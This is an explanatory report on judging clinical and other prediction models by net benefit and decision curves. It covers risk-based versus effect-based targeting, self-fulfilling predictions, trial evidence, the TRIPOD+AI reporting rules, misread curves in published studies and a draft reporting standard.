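A field experiment shows how badly targeting by risk can work. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed two trials with more than 53,000 students at community colleges of the City University of New York, who must renew their federal financial aid applications every year. In the 2017 trial, a random half of the 25,167 students received extra texts and emails urging them to renew, which raised the share who did so by the June deadline from 37% to 43%.

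The researchers then estimated what would have happened if the colleges had reminded only half the students, under several ways of choosing them. As in the chemotherapy example, random assignment lets an analyst estimate the result of a policy that nobody carried out. To keep the test fair, they scored each student with models fitted to other students.

| Students who get reminders | Share who apply by the deadline | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
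|---|---|---|
| No one | 36.5% | 0% |
| The half least likely to apply | About 38.5% | Less than a third |
| A random half | About 40% | 50% |
| The half with the largest effects, estimated with a causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects, estimated with a simpler model | About 41.6% | About 75% |

Reminding the students least likely to apply, who were at the highest risk of losing their aid, worked worse than choosing students at random. Poor prediction probably doesn't explain this, because Athey and colleagues found it straightforward to predict who would apply without a reminder. More likely, a text message can't persuade students who are far from applying, some of whom had already dropped out. It works better on students who are close to applying and need only a reminder.

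The causal forest is a machine learning method that groups similar students and compares those who got reminders with those who didn't. The simpler model uses only each student's predicted chance of applying and assumes that a reminder multiplies the odds by the same factor for everyone. If that factor were 1.35, a reminder would raise a 10% chance to 13%, a 50% chance to 57% and a 90% chance to 92%, so the students in the middle would gain most. If reminders had cut everyone's risk of not applying by the same proportion, the students at highest risk would have gained most. We can't tell which pattern holds from data on risk alone, because it depends on the action.

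Estimated effects are much noisier than estimated risks. Even with 25,000 students, the causal forest's estimates were poorly calibrated, and the simpler model performed better. Athey and colleagues cite research by Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022) in which ranking people by predicted outcome could be better when effect estimates were noisy. A hospital with a small trial might therefore do better to rank patients by risk, if it has evidence that benefit rises with risk.

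The experiment is strong evidence about reminders. Ascarza (2018) similarly found that a customer retention programme did considerably worse when it targeted the customers most likely to leave than when it targeted by estimated effect. But the colleges never used the targeted policies. Reminders are also cheap and did not appear to discourage anyone, so the colleges could have reminded everyone. Choosing the right people matters more when the action is scarce or harmful, as with visits and chemotherapy.

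### When treatment changes the outcomes in the data

Even the risk is hard to estimate if some people in the data have already had the action. Suppose the hospital switches on its alarm, visits all 250 flagged patients and a year later calculates net benefit from its new records. If a visit prevents a patient from deteriorating, the analyst counts that patient as a false positive, because the patient was flagged and stayed well.

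| Share of deteriorations that visits prevent | Deteriorations recorded among the 250 visited | Apparent positive predictive value | Apparent net benefit at a threshold of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 32% | 0.061 |
| 50% | 40 | 16% | 0.017 |
| 80% | 16 | 6% | −0.010 |

The alarm looks worse as the visits become more effective. In the last row, the hospital would appear better off without the alarm, even though it prevents 64 deteriorations per 1,000 patients.

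Records from before the alarm can have the same problem, because nurses were already calling for help when patients looked ill. A model trained on such records predicts the risk under the care patients received at the time, which may be well below the risk without help. Pfohl and colleagues dealt with this by ending a patient's follow-up at the first statin prescription. That method requires records of who was treated and when, and a hospital may have no record of a nurse who stopped by and adjusted a patient's oxygen.

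Computer scientists call the wider phenomenon performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data after a model with parameters θ is deployed. A retrospective decision curve uses data from before deployment, but the model will operate on D(θ). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a medical example of each direction of change. A high predicted risk of readmission can prompt preventive care that keeps the patient out of hospital, while a high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies as predicted.

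Self-fulfilling predictions are more dangerous because the model appears to work. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) describes a hypothetical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. To reduce overtreatment, the centre starts reserving radiotherapy for the patients a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

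An invented example shows that net benefit can also fail to reveal this. Suppose 500 patients have fast-growing tumours, and 40% survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20% without it. Another 500 have slow-growing tumours, and 70% survive six months either way. When the centre stops treating the first group, 100 more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC for predicting survival rises from 0.65 to 0.75. If an analyst counts treated survivors as true positives, the model's net benefit at a threshold of 50% is 0.20 both before and after the change. Its lead over treating everyone appears to grow from 0.10 to 0.30, because more patients in the first group die without treatment, which makes treating them look even more futile.

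*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, and this excludes people who have had a stem-cell transplant. Their survival may worsen because they no longer get the machine. If ECMO improves enough to save some of them, the hospital won't find out because it no longer uses ECMO to treat them.

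Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed outcomes, because either patients get the same treatment as before or the treatment has no effect on those for whom it changed. Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no predictor and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Still, they are a reason not to routinely recalibrate a model in use. If visits prevent half of all deteriorations, recalibrating the hospital's model on its new records would halve the scores of flagged patients. The 130 patients with true risks between 10% and 20% would then fall below the 10% cut-off and lose their visits, although 20 of them will deteriorate without one.

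### What only a trial of the system can show

A trial of a treatment shows whether the treatment works, but not whether an alarm leads staff to give it to the right patients. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from model to outcome into steps. Clinicians may not see the recommendation, they may see it but change it, and the treatment they choose may not be given. The same model with the same threshold can therefore produce different outcomes in different hospitals.

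An overall compliance rate doesn't describe these steps well enough. Suppose staff follow 80% of the hospital's 250 alerts and ignore the other 50. If the ignored alerts are for patients with risks between 10% and 20%, staff miss about eight patients who will deteriorate. If they are for patients among the 60 at highest risk, staff miss about 32. Yang and colleagues add that a patient getting the recommended treatment doesn't prove that the model had any influence, since the clinician might have chosen it anyway.

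Net benefit is measured relative to treating no one, but the alarm should usually be compared with current care. Suppose that without the alarm, nurses call the team to 100 of every 1,000 patients, 45 of whom would deteriorate. The net benefit of the nurses' judgement alone is 0.045 − 0.055/9 = 0.039. The alarm's net benefit of 0.061 is then an improvement of only 0.022, even if staff answer every alert.

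Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomized trial the best test. Some randomly chosen caregivers get access to the model and others don't, and the difference in their patients' outcomes is the effect of using it. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but other policies may change at the same time. A trial also measures effects that don't depend on any single alert, such as closer monitoring of the whole ward. But it usually tests only one or two versions of a system, so a decision curve is still useful for choosing the model and cut-off to test.

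The Epic Deterioration Index has both kinds of evidence, but its net benefit in the Yale New Haven data and the fall in mortality at RWJBarnabas are too different to compare directly. The net benefit is based on deteriorations caught rather than deaths, the hospitals are different, and the fall in mortality comes from a before-and-after comparison.

A hospital could make the comparison properly by predicting the effect from its own records and then running a trial. In the example, the alarm reaches 35 more deteriorating patients per 1,000 than the nurses do. If visits prevent half of these deteriorations, the deterioration rate should fall from 7.75% to 6%. A trial would need about 3,300 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if it randomized whole wards. If the rate fell by much less, the hospital could check how many at-risk patients the team had visited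 in each arm. A small difference in visits would suggest a problem with the alerts or the staff's response to them, and a large one would suggest that visits prevent fewer deteriorations than the hospital assumed.

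## Net benefit as a reporting standard for AI systems

To predict what an alarm will achieve, a hospital needs the developer to publish how many patients the alarm flags at each cut-off, how many of those patients deteriorate, and how well the scores match the true risks. An AUC provides none of these figures, and whether developers publish them depends largely on what journals, regulators and buyers ask for.

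### What guidelines recommend and what they require

The 2015 TRIPOD checklist is the standard one for papers on medical prediction models. Its explanatory notes recommend that every paper report discrimination and calibration, and list decision curves as one of several newer options.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced that checklist with one that covers machine learning as well as regression. The new checklist was based on two survey rounds, with 170 and 200 respondents, and a consensus meeting. Under one of its 27 items, researchers must list and justify the measures they used, with discrimination, calibration and clinical utility given as examples. A paper can therefore satisfy that item by reporting and justifying an AUC, without mentioning net benefit. Collins and colleagues intend this, because the checklist is meant to set a minimum for describing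 a study, not to prescribe how to evaluate a model. For judging a study's quality, they refer readers to a separate tool, since updated in *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025).

Under the checklist, researchers who develop a model should explain how they chose any cut-offs, but researchers who only test an existing model don't have to. This is a gap because a hospital choosing an alarm would rely mainly on studies that test existing models.

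After reviewing 32 measures, Van Calster and colleagues go further and call a measure of clinical utility essential, but they give net benefit only as an example. They also discuss expected cost, which, like regret, is a weighted sum of the two kinds of error. Theirs is the strongest guidance, yet it recommends net benefit without requiring it, and they have no power to enforce it.

Hospitals must by law comply with the American rule against discrimination by patient care tools, but they can choose how. A hospital could use decision curves for each patient group as part of that effort, though the rule doesn't require them.

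### How well researchers draw and read the curves

Many researchers publish decision curves voluntarily. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* counts more than 1,500 papers from 2022 that mention the method in their abstracts. In *A Systematic Review of the Literature Demonstrates Some Errors in the Use*, Capogrosso and Vickers (2019) checked 50 papers to see how well researchers use the method.

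| What Capogrosso and Vickers found | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Unsuitable range of thresholds | 54% |
| No smoothing of the curve | 50% |
| Unclear whether the curve was corrected for overfitting | 61% of those that corrected the model |
| Clear statement of the decision | 81% |
| Correct outcome | 92% |
| Correct interpretation | 92% |

The first row matters most for a reporting standard because the range of thresholds reflects the value judgement. With only 50 papers, the true share could be between about 40% and 68%. Missing smoothing is a less serious error, since *Seven Common Errors* recommends smoothing but acknowledges that some statisticians prefer to show the data as they are. Overfitting is more serious because it can make a useless model look useful.

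About a fifth of the papers did not clearly state the decision. Without a stated decision, nobody can judge how much harm a false positive does, so the threshold has no meaning. *Seven Common Errors* makes an exception for general forecasts, such as how long a cancer patient is likely to live, which people use for many personal decisions.

The 92% rate of correct interpretation is encouraging, although one of the two reviewers invented the method. It seems to conflict with a guide from the same year, in which Vickers and colleagues describe widespread misunderstanding of decision curves. They suggest labelling the vertical axis "benefit" and the horizontal axis "preference" to make the charts easier to read. Both findings may be right, because people who draw decision curves for a paper have probably read more about the method than the paper's readers.

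### Two studies that misread the highest point

Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT*, trained a model to find bowel cancer that has spread to the liver. They report that net benefit is optimal at a threshold of about 50% and conclude that the model offers the greatest clinical advantage there.

The paper's own figures rule out a peak in the model's net benefit near a threshold of 50%. The paper reports that the model's curve overlaps the line for treating everyone at thresholds below 30%, and treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.41 at a threshold of 5%. At 50%, the counts from the paper's chosen cut-off give the model a net benefit of only about 0.27. The peak near 50% must be in the model's lead over the default policies, which is normally largest when the threshold equals the prevalence. In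 this test set, 44% of patients (410 of 930) had metastases.

The researchers had added 197 patients from a public collection in which everyone had metastases, which raised the prevalence. Among the 733 patients from the participating hospitals, it was 29%. Without the added patients, the peak would probably have been at a lower threshold, although the harm of a false alarm would have been the same.

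Mali and colleagues stress that a missed metastasis can delay treatment, which suggests a threshold well below 50%. They don't specify what would follow a positive result, so readers can't work out a better threshold.

If a positive result led to an MRI scan, and radiologists had agreed in advance on thresholds of 5% to 20%, the researchers should have written that the model, with its scores read as probabilities, is no better than scanning everyone. They should have added that recalibration might change this. The calibration slope was 3.4, whereas accurate scores would have a slope of 1. A slope above 1 means that the scores are not extreme enough, although the researchers interpret it as slight overconfidence. At their chosen cut-off of 0.4369, the model flags 429 patients, 338 of them correctly. For someone with a threshold of 20%, the net benefit is then 0.339, compared with 0.301 for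 scanning everyone. The model may therefore be useful at a threshold where the published curve shows no advantage.

Weber, Weber and Lopez Alcaraz (2025), in *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning*, make a similar mistake at the other end of the chart. They suggest that their model may be especially valuable for finding depression early because its net benefit is highest at low thresholds. But the net benefit of referring everyone is also highest there, approaching the prevalence of 30%, so a high value doesn't distinguish the model from referring everyone.

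The paper's error rates all correspond to a test set of 46 people, 14 of them depressed. The model labelled 11 people as depressed, 8 of them correctly.

| Policy | Net benefit at a threshold of 10% | Net benefit at a threshold of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Refer the people labelled depressed | 0.167 | 0.158 |
| Refer everyone | 0.227 | 0.130 |

Weber and colleagues could have written that, for a clinic with a 20% threshold, using the labels looks slightly better than referring everyone, but that it looks worse at a 10% threshold. Their curve suggests that a lower cut-off might make the model useful at 10% too. They should also have warned that 14 depressed people are too few to settle either comparison.

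### Confidence intervals or the value of more data

Researchers get conflicting advice on whether to report confidence intervals for net benefit. Collins and colleagues ask for confidence intervals around estimates of performance. Van Calster and colleagues also want them where possible, except for measures of clinical utility such as net benefit, and describe this exception as a matter of recent debate. Collins, Moons and Van Calster helped write both documents.

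The depression study shows why many people want net benefit reported with confidence intervals. At a threshold of 20%, using the labels had a net benefit 0.027 higher than referring everyone, but a 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the same counts, runs from about −0.09 to 0.15. At the lower end, using the labels would be as bad as missing nine more depressed people per 100. A clinic that saw only the two estimates would not know that such a large loss was possible. Vickers and colleagues proposed a method for calculating intervals in 2008, and other statisticians have since added significance tests for comparing two policies.

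Opponents of these tests reply that the clinic can't put off its decision about the next patient, so it should choose the policy with the higher expected net benefit. Keeping the old policy until the difference is statistically significant favours it merely because it came first. This rule can also require very large studies at low thresholds, where the lead over treating everyone is often small and each missed case counts heavily.

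Separate intervals for two policies are also easy to misread, so a report of uncertainty should give the interval for their difference. Suppose the hospital's figures come from a test on 1,000 patients. At a threshold of 5%, the net benefit is 0.076 for the model (interval 0.058 to 0.094) and 0.053 for visiting everyone (interval 0.033 to 0.072). The interval for the difference runs from 0.017 to 0.029, which leaves little doubt that the model is better, even though the separate intervals overlap. The difference is less uncertain than either score because both policies are tested on the same patients, and a sample with unusually many deteriorations raises both scores.

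The main alternative to significance testing is value of information analysis, which estimates how much better the decision would be, on average, with more data. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the hospital's alarm improves on current care by the equivalent of 30 true positives per 1,000 patients, and a 30% chance that it does worse by 20.

1. If the hospital decides now, switching the alarm on gains 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 20 = 15 true positives per 1,000 patients on average. Leaving it off gains nothing, so the hospital should switch it on.
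2. If the hospital could learn the truth first, it would switch the alarm on only in the good case. The average gain would be 0.7 × 30 = 21.
3. The difference, six true positives per 1,000 patients, is the expected value of perfect information.

For a hospital with 20,000 patients a year, that comes to 120 true positives a year, the most any study of this question could be worth. A real study would be worth less because it could be wrong. If it were right 90% of the time, whichever answer was true, the hospital would gain an average of 18.3 true positives per 1,000 patients by following it. The study would then be worth 3.3 per 1,000, a little over half as much as perfect information.

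The result depends on the size of the possible loss as well as its probability. If the chance of choosing wrongly were still 30%, but the alarm did worse by only one true positive per 1,000 patients in the bad case, perfect information would be worth just 0.3 true positives per 1,000 patients.

The same reasoning applies to the whole range of plausible values in the depression study. If that study is the only evidence, then at a threshold of 20% the labels have about a two-thirds chance of being better than referring everyone. Perfect information would be worth about 13 true positives per 1,000 people screened, almost half the expected gain of 27. A service that plans to screen many people should collect more data and could use the labels in the meantime.

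That last step assumes that the decision can be reversed. Suppose a one-year study would settle the question for the hospital's alarm. If the hospital can switch the alarm off at any time, it should use it during the study and then follow the result. The expected gain over five years is then 15 + 4 × 21 = 99 true positives for every 1,000 patients admitted each year. If buying the alarm commits the hospital for all five years, the expected gain is 5 × 15 = 75 from buying now and 4 × 21 = 84 from waiting for the study. The hospital should then wait, even though the alarm is probably beneficial. An irreversible purchase is therefore a good reason for caution, and the hospital can account for it without a significance test.

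### Would a standard improve decisions?

A requirement to report net benefit would make developers state whose false alarms and missed cases they are weighing, and how, and compare their system with having no system. Van Calster and colleagues show what such reporting can add, using ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from several countries gave risk thresholds from 5% to 40% for advanced surgery. The researchers tested the model on 894 women, 49% of whom had a malignant tumour.

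The model had an AUC of 0.91 and a higher net benefit than either default policy throughout the range. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, however, its net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for performing advanced surgery on everyone. This gain is equivalent to about one more correctly treated woman per 100. It may well be worth having, since the model costs little to use, but its size could not have been inferred from the AUC.

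The case against a standard is that developers could comply with it and still mislead. They can choose the thresholds after seeing the results, or show whichever range looks best. Mali and colleagues report in their abstract that the model is better than both default policies at thresholds from 30% to 40%, but in their results the range is 30% to 75%. Centring the range on the prevalence can be especially misleading. *Seven Common Errors* describes a cancer model that looks useful at thresholds from 25% to 50% but does harm at 10%, the usual threshold for a biopsy. A developer could still truthfully claim that such a model has a benefit over a wide range.

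A vendor could also raise an alarm's net benefit by testing it on sicker patients. At a threshold of 20%, the liver model's flags have a net benefit of 0.34 in the full test set, but only about 0.20 without the 197 patients who all had metastases.

Net benefit can also look more precise than it is. With a cut-off of 10%, the hospital's alarm has a net benefit of 0.065 at a threshold of 8% and 0.057 at a threshold of 12%. Few panels could say which threshold they prefer, so a ranking of models that depends on the third decimal place means little.

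Most of these problems affect existing measures too. A vendor can pick a flattering cut-off before reporting sensitivity, and a sicker sample raises the positive predictive value. Van Calster and colleagues want researchers to publish protocols in advance and to share data and code where possible, to prevent what they call "performance hacking". The TRIPOD+AI checklist is less strict about protocols, since researchers can comply by stating that they didn't prepare one.

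The objection about values is harder to answer, because the developer who draws the chart chooses its range of thresholds and so decides which preferences count as reasonable. The chart leaves out patients whose thresholds fall outside that range. Publishing the underlying counts lets a hospital apply other thresholds, although most patients will never do so themselves. A standard that required only a decision curve would mainly give vendors a more persuasive chart. It would be worth adopting if it also fixed the range in advance and required developers to publish the counts.

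### What a sufficient report would contain

The table drafts such a standard and fills it in for the hospital's alarm. The panel is invented, like the rest of the example.

| What to report | Entry for the hospital's alarm | In the TRIPOD+AI checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| The action, and what happens without the system | A visit by the response team. Without the alarm, nurses call the team to 100 of every 1,000 patients | Partly, as the model's intended purpose |
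| The range of thresholds, who chose it and when | 5% to 20%. Two nurses, two doctors and three patients chose it before the test | Partly, and only for papers that develop a model |
| Calibration near those thresholds | Of patients who score 5% to 10%, 8% deteriorate. Of those who score 10% to 20%, 15% do | As an example of a measure |
| True and false positives at each cut-off, per 1,000 patients | 92 and 308 at 5%, 80 and 170 at 10%, 60 and 60 at 20% | No |
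| Net benefit of the system, the default policies and current care | At 10%: alarm 0.061, nurses alone 0.039, everyone 0, no one 0 | As an example of a measure |
| Results for each group | At 10%, better than both default policies in poorer and richer districts | Yes, for key groups |
| Capacity | With 60 visits per 1,000 patients, net benefit at 10% falls from 0.061 to 0.036 | No |
| Uncertainty about differences | At 5%, the lead over visiting everyone is 0.023 (0.017 to 0.029) | Yes, as confidence intervals |

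A developer that provides only one row should provide the counts. A hospital with a threshold of 7% has a harm weight of 7/93, so the 5% cut-off has a net benefit of 0.092 − 0.308 × 7/93 = 0.069, compared with 0.067 for the 10% cut-off. The hospital can make this comparison even if the developer never considered a threshold of 7%. It can also use the counts to check the developer's claims, as was possible with the liver study. A vendor that keeps its scores secret can still publish the counts for each available setting.

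The counts should also be available for each group. Readers can use them to check whether the alarm beats the default policies in that group and to see how few cases some groups have. Comparing how well off the groups are requires subgroup net benefit.

The threshold row needs more than a pair of numbers and could include the question the panel answered, such as the biopsy question from Vickers and colleagues, along with the answers. If patients on the panel choose 5% and nurses choose 20%, readers should see both figures, since a midpoint of 12.5% would represent neither group. The panel should choose before anyone calculates the results, and a dated public protocol would show that it did. A developer who wants a single score can then average regret over the agreed range.

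Developers can't know every hospital's staffing, but they should report results for several capacity limits, such as 60, 120 and 250 visits per 1,000 patients, and state whether staff see the scores or only the alerts. Researchers should also describe any intervention that patients in the data had already received, because successful treatment can prevent the predicted outcome and make a useful alarm look wrong. The TRIPOD+AI checklist includes an item on treatments.

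A hospital can include these rows in its purchasing requirements before any journal or regulator adopts them, and ask competing vendors to fill them in using data from the same patients. Vendors would then gain no advantage from choosing a sicker sample.

### Uses outside medicine

Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts would meet the most important part of this standard because the counts survive. A tornado followed 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts and 23 of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado. The forecasts were therefore better than both always warning and never warning for anyone with a threshold between about 0.9% and 28%.

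Two rows would have to change, though. The counts are per forecast instead of per patient, so the report must define the area and period each forecast covers. A single warning also reaches many people with different thresholds, so no small panel can choose a threshold for all of them. Forecasters would do better to publish probabilities, with their calibration, and let people decide when to take shelter.

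The net benefit calculation needs a larger change for the reminders that Athey and colleagues studied, because those reminders helped the students at highest risk less than students chosen at random. For this kind of action, the report should replace true positives with the increase in applications, measured in a randomized trial. The threshold becomes the smallest increase in a student's chance of applying that justifies a reminder.

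A company that uses test scores in hiring could report true and false positives for each group, which might reveal that the test works badly for one of them. In the United States, the company would then have to improve the test or move the cut-off for everyone, because Title VII prohibits separate cut-offs by traits such as race or sex. The row on who chose the thresholds would need more detail than in medicine. A patient usually experiences both the benefit and the harm of a visit, whereas an employer gains from a good hire and a rejected applicant bears much of the harm of a mistake. The report should therefore give the employer's range of thresholds and the applicants' range separately.
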